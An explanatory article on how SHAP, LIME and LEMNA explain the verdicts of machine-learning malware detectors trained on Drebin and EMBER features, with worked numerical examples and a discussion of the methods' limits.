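# SHAP and LIME explanations of malware detectors, and whether smaller feature sets make them more useful

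## How malware detectors represent programs, and what explaining a verdict means

Malware is software written to harm a computer, its data or its user. Antivirus products long detected it by signature, a hash or byte string that identifies a known malicious program. Signatures fail on programs nobody has seen before, so vendors and researchers now also use machine learning. They collect many programs already labelled malicious or benign, measure the same properties, called features, of each, and fit a model that turns the measurements into a score. If a new program scores above a chosen threshold, the model's verdict is "malicious". A detector commonly uses thousands of features.

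A malware detector's score comes without reasons. SHAP and LIME are general-purpose tools that explain the verdict afterwards by giving each feature of the program a number, called its attribution, for its share in the verdict. With thousands of features, the result can be very long. It can be shortened by showing the analyst only the largest attributions from the same large model, or by training the detector on few features to begin with. Only the second method changes the detector, so evidence that one is useful does not show that the other is.

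Either way, an explanation can only refer to the detector's features, so what an analyst reads depends first on how the detector's designers chose to turn a program into numbers. The detectors below all use static analysis, which means reading the file without running it.

### From an Android app to a Drebin vector

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. An Android app is a package of compiled code and a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the app needs. Drebin collects eight sets of text strings in one pass over the code and manifest.

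Four sets come from the manifest: the hardware the app asks for, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the intents it listens for. An intent is a message that Android passes between programs. Malware often listens for BOOT_COMPLETED, for example, so that it can start as soon as the phone restarts. The other four sets come from the code: calls to functions that Android protects with a permission, the permissions those calls actually use, calls on a chosen list of suspicious ones (such as reading the device's identity number or running external commands), and every network address.

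Arp and colleagues pooled all the distinct strings in their collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, which gave roughly 545,000 features. The number is presumably so high because developers can invent component names and web addresses. Each app is represented by a vector with one position per feature, which holds a 1 if the app contains that string and a 0 if it does not. An app that sends premium-rate text messages has a 1 at SEND_SMS and at android.hardware.telephony, and may have a 0 at DELETE_PACKAGES.

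Nearly all the other positions are 0 as well. An app of *m* bytes can contain at most *m* feature strings, and far fewer in practice because each string takes up many bytes. So the number of ones depends on the size of the app, not the length of the vector.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine. Training gives every feature *s* a weight *w*ₛ, positive if the feature points towards malware and negative if it points away. The score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

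f(x) = Σ wₛ, over all features s in x

The detector labels a program malicious when its score, f(x), exceeds a threshold. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps, Drebin caught 94% of the malware.

Because the score is a plain sum, the explanation costs almost nothing. Drebin keeps the *k* largest weights on the malicious side and puts the corresponding features into ready-made sentences, such as "App uses hardware feature camera." For FakeInstaller, a family of malware that sends costly text messages, the five largest contributions, averaged over the family, were these:

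| Feature | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| sendSMS | suspicious call | 1.12 |
| SEND_SMS | requested permission | 0.84 |
| android.hardware.telephony | hardware | 0.57 |
| sendTextMessage | restricted call | 0.52 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE | requested permission | 0.50 |

The list fits what the malware does, but four of its five rows concern text messaging, and the telephony entry appears in a manifest automatically when an app requests SMS permission. Several features therefore reflect the same fact about the program, and this kind of correlation causes serious problems for SHAP and LIME.

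The list also omits part of the reason for some verdicts. Arp and colleagues looked at benign apps that Drebin had wrongly flagged and found that most used SMS functions and read sensitive data, and that many showed very little benign behaviour. The explanation shows the user the SMS use and data access. It cannot show the lack of benign behaviour, because that is a lack of features with negative weights and the explanation lists only the largest positive weights.

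### From a Windows program to an EMBER vector

Windows programs come as Portable Executable (PE) files. A PE file begins with headers that describe it, followed by sections that hold code and data. An import table lists the library functions that the program calls. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides the features of 1.1 million PE files as a public benchmark. It omits the programs themselves because many of the benign ones are copyrighted and the malicious ones are dangerous to share.

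One file in their paper is 33,334 bytes long. Its header describes a console program compiled for the Intel 386 in April 2013. It has 41 imports, including GetTickCount, and no digital signature. Its code section, .text, is 3,584 bytes long and has an entropy of 6.37 bits per byte. Entropy measures how evenly the byte values are distributed. The maximum is 8, and compressed or encrypted data come close to it. The file contains 170 readable strings and no web addresses.

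EMBER's code turns these raw facts into a vector of fixed length. Connors and Sarkar (2022), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files*, list the size of each feature group in the second version of the format:

| Group | What it records | Columns | Hashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte histogram | share of each of the 256 byte values | 256 | no |
| Byte-entropy histogram | which byte values occur in regions of which entropy | 256 | no |
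| Strings | number, length and characters of readable strings; counts of URLs, paths and registry keys | 104 | no |
| General | file size, number of imports and exports, presence of a signature | 10 | no |
| Header | timestamp, target machine, versions, code size | 62 | partly |
| Sections | name, size and entropy of each section | 255 | mostly |
| Imports | libraries and functions the program calls | 1,280 | yes |
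| Exports | functions the program offers to others | 128 | yes |
| Data directories | sizes and addresses of tables such as resources | 30 | no |

To build the byte-entropy histogram, the code moves a 2,048-byte window through the file in steps of 1,024 bytes. At each step, it computes the window's entropy and pairs that value with every byte in the window. It then counts the pairs in a grid of 16 entropy levels by 16 ranges of byte value, which makes 256 columns. A packed program, whose real code is compressed inside a wrapper, has many counts at the high-entropy end.

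These groups overlap. In the example file, the header's code size and the size of the .text section are both 3,584. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) stress in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that the groups are not independent signals, since packing or the choice of compiler alters several at once.

### EMBER-2018, EMBER2024 and BODMAS

The first EMBER vector had 2,351 columns. The 2018 release added the data directories, bringing the total to 2,381. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (Loi, Borile and Ucci, 2021) describes EMBER-2018 as a collection of one million files, with 600,000 labelled and 200,000 unlabelled files for training and the rest for testing.

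*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark with 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. The vector now has 2,568 columns. The additions include details of the digital signature and 88 columns for the warnings that a parser raises on malformed files, which are common among packed malware. The collection also includes 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. When a detector trained on the main set was tested on these instead of the ordinary test files, its area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that drop is due to the lower share of malware, because the hard files were tested with 303,000 benign ones, while the ordinary test set was half malware.

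EMBER2024 also covers Android apps, but only with the 696 columns that don't depend on the Windows format, which describe size, byte statistics and strings. A detector trained on only those columns ranked a random malicious app above a random benign one about 99% of the time. So an Android detector can perform well without a list of permissions. No explanation tool could report, as Drebin does, that such a detector flagged an app for asking to send text messages, unless a string pattern suggested it.

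BODMAS, a third dataset, adds dates, family labels and the malware files themselves. In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues collected 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files. The malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020, and each malicious file has one of 581 family labels that security analysts had checked. In the older EMBER data, by contrast, one common "family" was called "high", apparently a fragment of the phrase "Malicious (High Confidence)". The feature vectors have the same 2,381 columns as EMBER-2018, according to the project's page, *BODMAS Malware Dataset*, so a researcher can train on one dataset and test on the other. When Yang and colleagues did this, the F1 score of an EMBER-trained model (a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms) fell from 98.6% on its own validation data to 92.1% on files from September 2020. The malware binaries matter most for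 work on explanations, because an analyst can open the file and check whether a highlighted feature corresponds to anything in it.

### Why a hashed column may have no name

Windows programs can import an enormous number of different functions, and new names keep turning up. A column for each would make the vector unmanageable. EMBER uses feature hashing instead, a method that Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, put in its usual form. One function, h, assigns every name to one of m columns. A second, ξ, assigns every name a sign, +1 or −1. The value of column i is then

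φᵢ(x) = Σ ξ(j)·xⱼ, over all names j with h(j) = i

where xⱼ is 1 if the program imports function j and 0 if it does not.

Take four columns, and suppose the hash functions give these results:

| Imported function | Column | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| kernel32.dll:GetTickCount | 1 | + |
| kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA | 3 | + |
| ws2_32.dll:connect | 3 | − |

A program that imports only GetTickCount has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). A program that imports all three functions has the same vector, because the second and third cancel in column 3. The model therefore gives both programs the same output, although the second can open a network connection.

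The random signs make collisions cancel out on average. Weinberger and colleagues proved that the resulting error shrinks as the number of columns grows. In their spam filter, which handled 40 million distinct words, about four million columns worked as well as no hashing. EMBER uses far fewer columns, 256 for library names and 1,024 for functions, yet detectors trained on it perform well.

Hashing is a bigger problem for the person reading the explanation. SHAP may give a large attribution to import column 700, but that column stands for every function name that hashes to it. Anderson and Roth used hashing code from the scikit-learn library, whose manual, *Feature extraction*, warns that the hasher does not store its inputs and cannot reverse the operation. The values are also odd to read. Connors and Sarkar found import columns with values as low as −882,858, although a count of functions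 cannot be negative.

Analysts can partly work around this because EMBER also stores the raw features. They can hash one file's imports again and see which of them landed in column 700, which gives the candidates in that file. This doesn't show which names led the model to rely on the column, since other programs in the training data may have filled it with different functions. Imports and exports take up 1,408 of the 2,381 columns in EMBER-2018, so the problem affects about 59% of the vector.

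### The usual classifiers

Four kinds of model are common in this field. A linear model, such as Drebin's, adds up weighted features. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. LightGBM and XGBoost are the common implementations. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and non-linear functions.

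Connors and Sarkar compared all four models on EMBER-2018. Logistic regression, a linear model, classified 87.4% of the files correctly, the random forest 92.0%, LightGBM 93.6% and a small neural network 95.2%. LightGBM did slightly better than the neural network on the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking across thresholds, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The gap between the linear model and the rest is clearer, and it is why people use models they cannot interpret.

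A person can follow a single small decision tree, but a detector that combines hundreds of trees is too large to read this way. The LightGBM detector that Joyce and colleagues trained on EMBER2024 has 500 trees with up to 64 end points each, or up to 32,000 in total, and each file passes through all 500 trees.

### Built-in and post-hoc, local and global

Lin and Chang (2021), in *Towards interpreting ML-based automated malware detection models*, classify explanations in two ways. The first separates built-in explanations, which come from the model's structure, from post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces after training without changing the model. The second separates local explanations, which concern the verdict on one program, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. SHAP and LIME are post-hoc and, in their basic use, local.

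Drebin has built-in explanations, both local and global. The weights of the features in one app are a local explanation. The full set of weights is in principle a global one, but nobody can take in 545,000 numbers. Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* that even a transparent model may need post-hoc explanation once it becomes complex.

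Built-in explanations have the advantage of coming directly from the detector's own calculation. Drebin adds up feature weights to reach a verdict, so those weights are accurate about its arithmetic, even if a short list omits some of them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation and can be wrong about the model. Neither kind guarantees that the model is right about malware. If a detector has learned a quirk of its training data, an accurate explanation will simply show that quirk.

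### Who reads the explanation

Mohseni and colleagues mention analysts who must triage an alert, justify a quarantine or audit a model before deployment. These are different jobs, and they call for different explanations. (How security staff actually use explanations is a question for experiments.)

An incident responder has to decide quickly whether each alert in a queue is real. This requires a short local explanation in terms that are easy to check, such as a requested permission or a contacted host. Sentences like Drebin's suit this job, but a responder can't easily check a label like "import column 700".

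A reverse engineer takes a suspicious program apart to find out what it does, and has hours or days to do it. A longer list of features is acceptable here if it helps the engineer decide where to look. The engineer can trace the name of a called function to a place in the code, but a raised share of zero bytes describes the whole file, so it doesn't narrow the search.

The maintainer of the model cares less about any one file than about whether the detector has learned something that will still hold next year and on other people's computers. Checking this requires a global view of the model, or local explanations gathered over many files. In *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, Daoudi, Allix and colleagues complain that published evaluations mostly count right and wrong classifications and neglect why anyone should consider the model reliable.

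An old detector from Adobe illustrates the worry. It was a decision tree that used only seven features, so it was very easy to read. Its benign training files were largely parts of Windows, and other researchers suspected that it had learned to separate Windows components from everything else. When Anderson and Roth ran it on the EMBER test files, it flagged 53% of the benign ones as malware. They left open whether the cause was biased training data, outdated training data or both.

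## How LIME explains a malware verdict

A person can read Drebin's weights directly, but most detectors have no such weights. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model, called the surrogate, that imitates the detector near one program, and then reports the surrogate's weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a method for explaining any classifier, so it needs only the detector's outputs.

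### The algorithm

1. Make N altered copies of the program's feature vector, for instance by switching some features off at random.
2. Run the detector on each copy and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using at most K features.
5. Report the K coefficients as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

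ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the program's vector, f is the detector, and f(x) is the probability of malware that it returns. G is the set of surrogates allowed, in this case linear models, and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², over all copies z

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The detector receives each copy as z, a full feature vector, while the surrogate receives it as z′, a row of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original the copy keeps. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight πₓ falls as that distance grows.

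The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if the surrogate uses K features or fewer and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the chosen features by least squares. Querying the detector takes most of the time. With 5,000 copies and a random forest of 1,000 trees, an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop.

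### A worked example

A hypothetical detector scores an Android app with four active features: SEND_SMS, android.hardware.telephony, BOOT_COMPLETED and INTERNET. The detector starts from 0.05 and adds 0.25 for SEND_SMS, 0.10 for telephony, 0.05 for BOOT_COMPLETED and 0.05 for INTERNET. It adds another 0.40 if the app has both SEND_SMS and BOOT_COMPLETED, because sending texts is more suspicious in an app that starts with the phone. The app's total score is 0.90. LIME has access only to the detector's scores, not to the rule that produces them.

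Four features allow sixteen on-off combinations. Suppose LIME uses each once, with the weight exp(−m/4.5) for a copy that has lost m features. Eight of the sixteen rows look like this:

| SEND_SMS | telephony | BOOT_COMPLETED | INTERNET | Detector's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
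| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Weighted least squares on all sixteen rows gives an intercept of −0.07 and these coefficients:

| Feature | LIME coefficient | Fall in the detector's score if the app loses only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| BOOT_COMPLETED | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| telephony | 0.10 | 0.10 |
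| INTERNET | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The surrogate ranks the features in the right order, but its two largest coefficients are too small. A linear surrogate has no term for SEND_SMS and BOOT_COMPLETED occurring together, so it averages the effect of SEND_SMS over copies with BOOT_COMPLETED and copies without it. The surrogate still accounts for 89% of the weighted variation in the scores, so a good overall fit doesn't guarantee accurate coefficients.

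With K = 2, the analyst would see only SEND_SMS at 0.47 and BOOT_COMPLETED at 0.27, but the detector would still use all four features.

Real output looks similar. In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) list the five features LIME gave for one app that their classifier labelled malicious: a call that reads the subscriber's identity (0.0234), BOOT_COMPLETED (0.0181), a call that reads the device's identity (0.0133), READ_SMS (0.0110) and a screen-layout call, addView (−0.0109). The list is easy to read and plausible, but the coefficients add up to only about 0.05. If they are on the usual probability scale, removing all five features would barely change the surrogate's score.

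### Whether absent features can be switched on

The original LIME algorithm only switches off features that the program has. This suits Drebin's vectors, which are almost entirely zeros. An app has 48 active features on average, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), so LIME needs to estimate only about 48 coefficients and can ignore the other half a million columns.

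The standard software library's documentation, LIME, describes separate explainers for text and for tables. The text explainer hides only words that are present, and a researcher can use it on Drebin by treating each app as a document made of feature strings. The table explainer redraws every column by default. Its source code, *lime tabular*, gives each categorical column a random value, drawn according to how often that value occurs in the training data, so it switches absent features on as well as present ones off.

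When LIME redraws a Drebin vector, the new row is hardly a neighbour of the original. It has about 48 features set to 1, like an average app, but they are mostly different from the features set to 1 in the original. A feature that only one of the 129,013 training apps contains will almost never reappear in 5,000 redrawn rows, which leaves no data for estimating its coefficient.

One advantage of redrawing absent features is that by switching some of them on, an explainer can give a coefficient to a feature's absence. It can then show that an app lacks benign behaviour, which Drebin's own explanations could not do and an explainer that only switches features off cannot do either.

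The library handles sparse input, a format that stores only the non-zero entries, differently. It alters only the features that are present. Unless the user has declared those features categorical, it treats them as continuous and draws new values from a normal distribution, so a permission can have the value 0.13 or −0.2 instead of 0 or 1.

EMBER's columns are mostly continuous, so LIME's table explainer divides each one into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each altered copy of the sample, it draws a bin at random for every column. The surrogate's input for a column is 1 if the copy falls in the same bin as the original and 0 if it doesn't. A coefficient for section entropy therefore measures the effect of keeping the entropy in its original bin, not of raising it by one bit.

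Switching features off also works badly for benign verdicts. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, tested a neural network trained on Drebin's features. They needed some altered copies to land in the opposite class, and found that 5% was enough in some cases. Only 31% of benign apps reached that share, because removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. If every copy gets the same label, the regression has no variation to fit and its coefficients are uninformative. Using probabilities instead of labels should help, since a score can change without crossing the threshold, and the library requires them anyway. A plain support vector machine like Drebin's doesn't produce probabilities, so the user must first convert its scores.

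### How close a copy has to be

Ribeiro and colleagues don't prescribe a distance measure, but they suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. For binary features, Euclidean distance is the square root of the number of changed features. Cosine distance depends on the share of active features that a copy has lost, so losing two of four gives the same distance as losing 24 of 48. LIME's explainer for tabular data uses Euclidean distance by default, while Warnecke and colleagues chose cosine distance.

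The kernel width σ can change the explanation even when the app and the detector stay the same. The library sets σ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which gives 1.5 for the four columns in the worked example. It also takes a square root of the weight, which gives exp(−D²/2σ²). Reducing σ to 0.5 would raise the coefficient of SEND_SMS from 0.47 to 0.60, and making σ very large would lower it to 0.45.

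On EMBER-2018 the default width is 36.6. If every column had four equally full bins, a redrawn copy would differ from the original in about three quarters of its 2,381 columns, and nearly every copy would have a weight between 0.50 and 0.53. The weighting would then do almost nothing, and the "local" surrogate would describe the detector's behaviour over a wide range of unlike vectors. (Columns that are mostly zero change less often, so real copies are somewhat closer.)

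With Drebin's 545,333 columns, LIME's default kernel width is about 554. Switching off all 48 features of an average app moves it a distance of only 6.9, so every perturbed copy of the app gets a weight above 0.999.

A width that is too small causes the opposite problem. DEEL-AI warns in the documentation for its own LIME implementation that the width must grow with the input, or all similarities will be close to zero. Only the original program would then count.

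*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that, even with a very large number of samples, LIME's default coefficients depend on the algorithm's settings as well as on the detector.

### Too few samples for too many features

The library draws 5,000 samples by default, whatever the length of the vector:

| Input | Coefficients to estimate | Samples per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, present features only | about 48 | about 104 |
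| EMBER-2018, all columns | 2,381 | 2.1 |
| Drebin, all columns | 545,333 | 0.009 |

With all of Drebin's columns, the fit is underdetermined. It has fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients match the 5,000 scores equally well. If two features are switched off in exactly the same rows, the scores determine only the sum of their coefficients. The split between them depends on the regression's penalty, so it is not evidence about which feature the detector used. Ridge regression, the library's default, penalises large coefficients and so divides the sum equally. The Lasso may keep one feature and drop the other.

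By this count, LIME has enough samples to fit the coefficients for EMBER-2018, but two samples per coefficient leave a lot of noise. Feature interactions that the linear surrogate can't represent act like random error, and a new draw of samples produces different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME.

Limiting the explanation to K features doesn't avoid the problem. When K is above six, the library first fits all the features, keeps the K with the largest weights and then fits those again. With K at ten, the final fit has plenty of samples for its ten coefficients, but the library selected those features using the noisy first fit. When K is six or less, the library adds features one at a time and searches all the columns at every step.

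Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights samples by distance. That is hard to accept for detectors on which the weights are nearly equal. Warnecke and colleagues ran LIME with 500 samples on an Android detector that reads up to about 520,000 raw instructions per app. The top 50 features of repeated runs overlapped by only 4%. The number of features may also keep growing. When *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) repeated Drebin's extraction on newer apps, the count rose from 535,000 to three million.

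Perturbing only the features that are present is the better default for Drebin-style vectors. EMBER has no equally simple remedy, because a zero in a byte histogram or a header field is a measurement and doesn't mean that something is absent. More samples would help there but would require more detector queries.

### Copies that match no program

When LIME switches features off at random, the result can describe an Android app that would not work, such as one that calls a texting function without permission to send texts.

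Windows features are more tightly connected because, as Mohseni and colleagues point out, bytes, entropy, strings, headers, imports and sections all come from one file structure. Redrawing columns separately breaks those links. The 256 shares in the byte histogram must add up to 1, and after separate redraws they generally won't. A copy can also have an import count of zero but nonzero values in the import columns. No file could produce feature vectors like these.

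The detector scores these vectors even though no real program could produce them. Its training did not determine what those scores should be, but LIME still fits the surrogate to them along with the rest. The explanation may therefore be accurate for impossible inputs but wrong for real software. Warnecke and colleagues discuss an attack that exploits this difference, in which a model built to deceive detects the artificial copies and uses a second, harmless-looking model to score them, so that the explanation does not reveal how it treats real inputs.

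### What K changes

K controls how many coefficients the analyst reads. The LIME library's default is 10, and Fan and colleagues used 5. Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant and left the choice of value to future work, but suggested it could be as large as the user can handle.

With a smaller K, thousands of features can still affect the detector's verdict, and the surrogate approximates the detector less accurately. Cutting the worked example from four features to two lowers the share of variation explained (R²) from 89% to 85%, and the loss would be greater for a detector that spreads its decision over hundreds of weak features. The library reports R² with every explanation, so an analyst can see when ten features are too few.

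### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) built *LEMNA*, a variant of LIME for security. They objected to LIME's assumptions that a detector is roughly linear near the program being explained and that features act independently.

LEMNA makes altered copies in the same way, by switching off random features, but replaces the single linear model with a mixture of C linear models:

y = Σ pₖ · (βₖ·z + εₖ), over k = 1 to C

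Here y is the detector's score for copy z, βₖ holds the coefficients of the k-th linear model, pₖ is that model's share of the mixture, and εₖ is random error. Several straight lines can follow a curved boundary that a single line would cut across.

To handle dependent features, LEMNA adds a fused lasso, a limit on how much the coefficients of neighbouring features may differ:

Σ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S, over j = 2 to the number of features

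A large S leaves the coefficients of neighbouring features unrestricted, but a small S forces them to be similar, so the features enter the explanation as a group. In a product review, LEMNA would then ideally highlight the phrase "not worth the price" instead of just the word "not".

The fitting procedure assigns each copy to one of the linear models, re-estimates each model from its assigned copies, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. LEMNA then takes the linear model that best approximates the detector near the original program and reports the features with the largest coefficients in that model.

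Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on two neural networks. One reads sequences of up to 200 bytes to find where functions begin in compiled programs. The other detects malicious PDF documents from 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript markers, and was trained and tested on about 10,000 files. Neither is an Android or Windows malware detector. With 500 copies and six linear models, LEMNA's typical error in reproducing the detector's score was 0.026 on the PDF files, compared with 0.118 for LIME. For the function-start network, its error was roughly 8 to 17 times smaller than LIME's.

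Guo and colleagues also copied the values of LEMNA's top five features from one PDF file into a file of the opposite class, which changed the verdict in 75% of cases. LIME did no better than choosing features at random on the PDF detector, which they attributed to the sparse feature vectors. Warnecke and colleagues later found LIME more accurate than LEMNA on their own version of the same detector, so LEMNA's advantage is in doubt.

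LEMNA's treatment of dependent features also offers little for detectors that use Drebin or EMBER features, except on ordered groups such as the byte histogram. Its fused penalty assumes that neighbouring features are related, which is true of bytes of code but often not of columns in a feature table. Drebin's columns have no natural order, and hashing places EMBER's imports in arbitrary columns. Guo and colleagues in effect turned the penalty off for PDF malware, setting S = 10,000, compared with S = 0.0001 for byte sequences.

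That leaves the mixture of linear models, which needs more data than LIME does. Six linear models over 135 features have up to 810 coefficients, and LEMNA estimated them from 500 copies. A model that flexible can closely match the detector's score even when its individual coefficients are wrong.

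## How SHAP explains a malware verdict

LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that has no obviously correct setting. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) avoids that choice. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) listed three properties that an explanation should have and showed that only one way of dividing a model's output among its features has all three. Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in game theory in 1953 for splitting a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the detector's score as the winnings.

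### The Shapley value

Suppose a detector checks only two permissions. Permission A lets an app send texts, and permission B lets it start when the phone restarts. The detector's score is 0.1 for an app with neither, 0.3 with only A, 0.2 with only B and 0.9 with both. An app with both therefore scores 0.8 more than an app with neither. To divide up that rise, add the permissions one at a time, in each possible order:

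| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.8. For d features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all sets S of features that leave out i

Here v is the value function, and v(S) is the detector's assumed output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the assumed output when feature i is added to S.

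Alone, A raises the score by 0.2 and B raises it by 0.1. The other 0.5 of the rise appears only when an app has both permissions. The Shapley value splits that 0.5 equally, so A gets 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and B gets 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The analyst sees only these totals and can't tell from A's 0.45 that removing A from this app would lower the score by 0.7, or that adding A to an app with neither permission would raise it by only 0.2.

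In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) separate these effects using SHAP interaction values, which form a table with one row and one column per feature. In this example, the diagonal holds 0.2 and 0.1, and the other two cells hold 0.25 each. For a file with EMBER-2018's 2,381 features, the table would have about 5.7 million cells.

SHAP and LIME can give similar values. In the earlier example with four features, the Shapley values are 0.45 for SEND_SMS, 0.25 for BOOT_COMPLETED, 0.10 for telephony and 0.05 for INTERNET, if a missing feature is treated as switched off. LIME's coefficients for the same features were 0.47, 0.27, 0.10 and 0.05. But the Shapley values and the starting score of 0.05 add up to exactly 0.90, the detector's score for the app, while LIME's surrogate gives the app 0.82.

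### What the three properties guarantee

That exact sum is the property of local accuracy:

f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, over all features i

The base value φ₀ is v(∅), the output when no features are known. Local accuracy guarantees that the base value and the attributions add up to the score, but not that the score is divided sensibly among the features, since giving all 0.8 to permission A would also produce the right total. Because local accuracy concerns the score rather than the verdict, the sum also doesn't identify the features that took the program over the detector's threshold.

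Missingness means that a feature gets an attribution of zero if adding it never changes v. This doesn't always guarantee zero for a feature that the detector ignores, because under some value functions such a feature can still change v if it is correlated with one that the detector uses.

"Missing" also doesn't mean that the app lacks the feature. For a linear detector such as Drebin, Lundberg and Lee's formula, which treats features as independent, gives

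φᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average value of feature i)

If a feature has a weight of −0.5 and 40% of the reference programs have it, an app without the feature gets −0.5 × (0 − 0.4) = +0.2, so the feature's absence counts towards malware. SHAP can therefore show a lack of benign behaviour, which Drebin's own explanations leave out.

Consistency means that if a feature adds at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. An older heuristic for trees, by Saabas, lacks this property because it adds features only in the order in which the tree tests them. Lundberg and colleagues show that it therefore gives too little credit to tests near the top of the tree, and that a feature's attribution can fall when the model changes to rely on it more. SHAP rules that out if only the model changes. If a vendor retrains a detector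 and also replaces the reference programs, a feature's attribution can fall even though its weight has risen.

None of the three properties concerns malware, so SHAP's explanation of a detector that flagged every program compiled in April 2013 would satisfy all three. The properties also do not specify the value function v. Mohseni and colleagues therefore describe SHAP as explaining a game that the analyst has chosen by deciding what counts as a feature and what happens when one is missing.

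### Filling in a missing feature

A trained detector needs a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a rule for filling in the features outside S. One older method, Shapley regression values, trains a separate model on every subset of features. SHAP instead uses the one trained detector and replaces the features outside S with values from other programs, called the background data. Because SHAP doesn't retrain the detector, a large attribution doesn't show that a detector trained without that feature would perform worse. The new detector might learn to use another feature instead.

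There are two main rules for filling the gaps:

Interventional SHAP: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

E is an average over the background data, x_S holds the program's own values for the features in S, and X_R holds the values drawn for the rest. Interventional SHAP draws those values independently of the known ones, as if someone could change the missing features without changing the others. Conditional SHAP uses the known features as evidence about the missing ones and draws only values that are likely given them.

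Suppose the background for the two-permission detector is 100 apps, of which 10 have both permissions, 20 have only A, 10 have only B and 60 have neither. Their average score, 0.23, is the base value under both rules. Interventional SHAP keeps A and draws B from all 100 apps. Twenty of them have B, so v({A}) is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. Conditional SHAP draws B only from the 30 apps that have A. A third of those have B, so v({A}) is 0.50. For v({B}), the same steps give 0.41 and 0.55.

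For an app with both permissions, interventional SHAP assigns 0.34 to A and 0.33 to B, while conditional SHAP assigns 0.31 to A and 0.36 to B. The top feature changes from A to B even though the detector and the app are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree in general only when the features are independent.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but used the interventional rule as an approximation, because conditional averages are hard to estimate. They are especially hard to estimate for EMBER vectors. Hardly any two files share the same values in hundreds of continuous columns, so a second model is needed to predict the missing values.

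In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the approximation is better than the definition. They reason that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so we should measure the effect of one input by setting its value and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the right rule depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the largest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. But when they simulated a drug response caused by 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking identified more of those 40.

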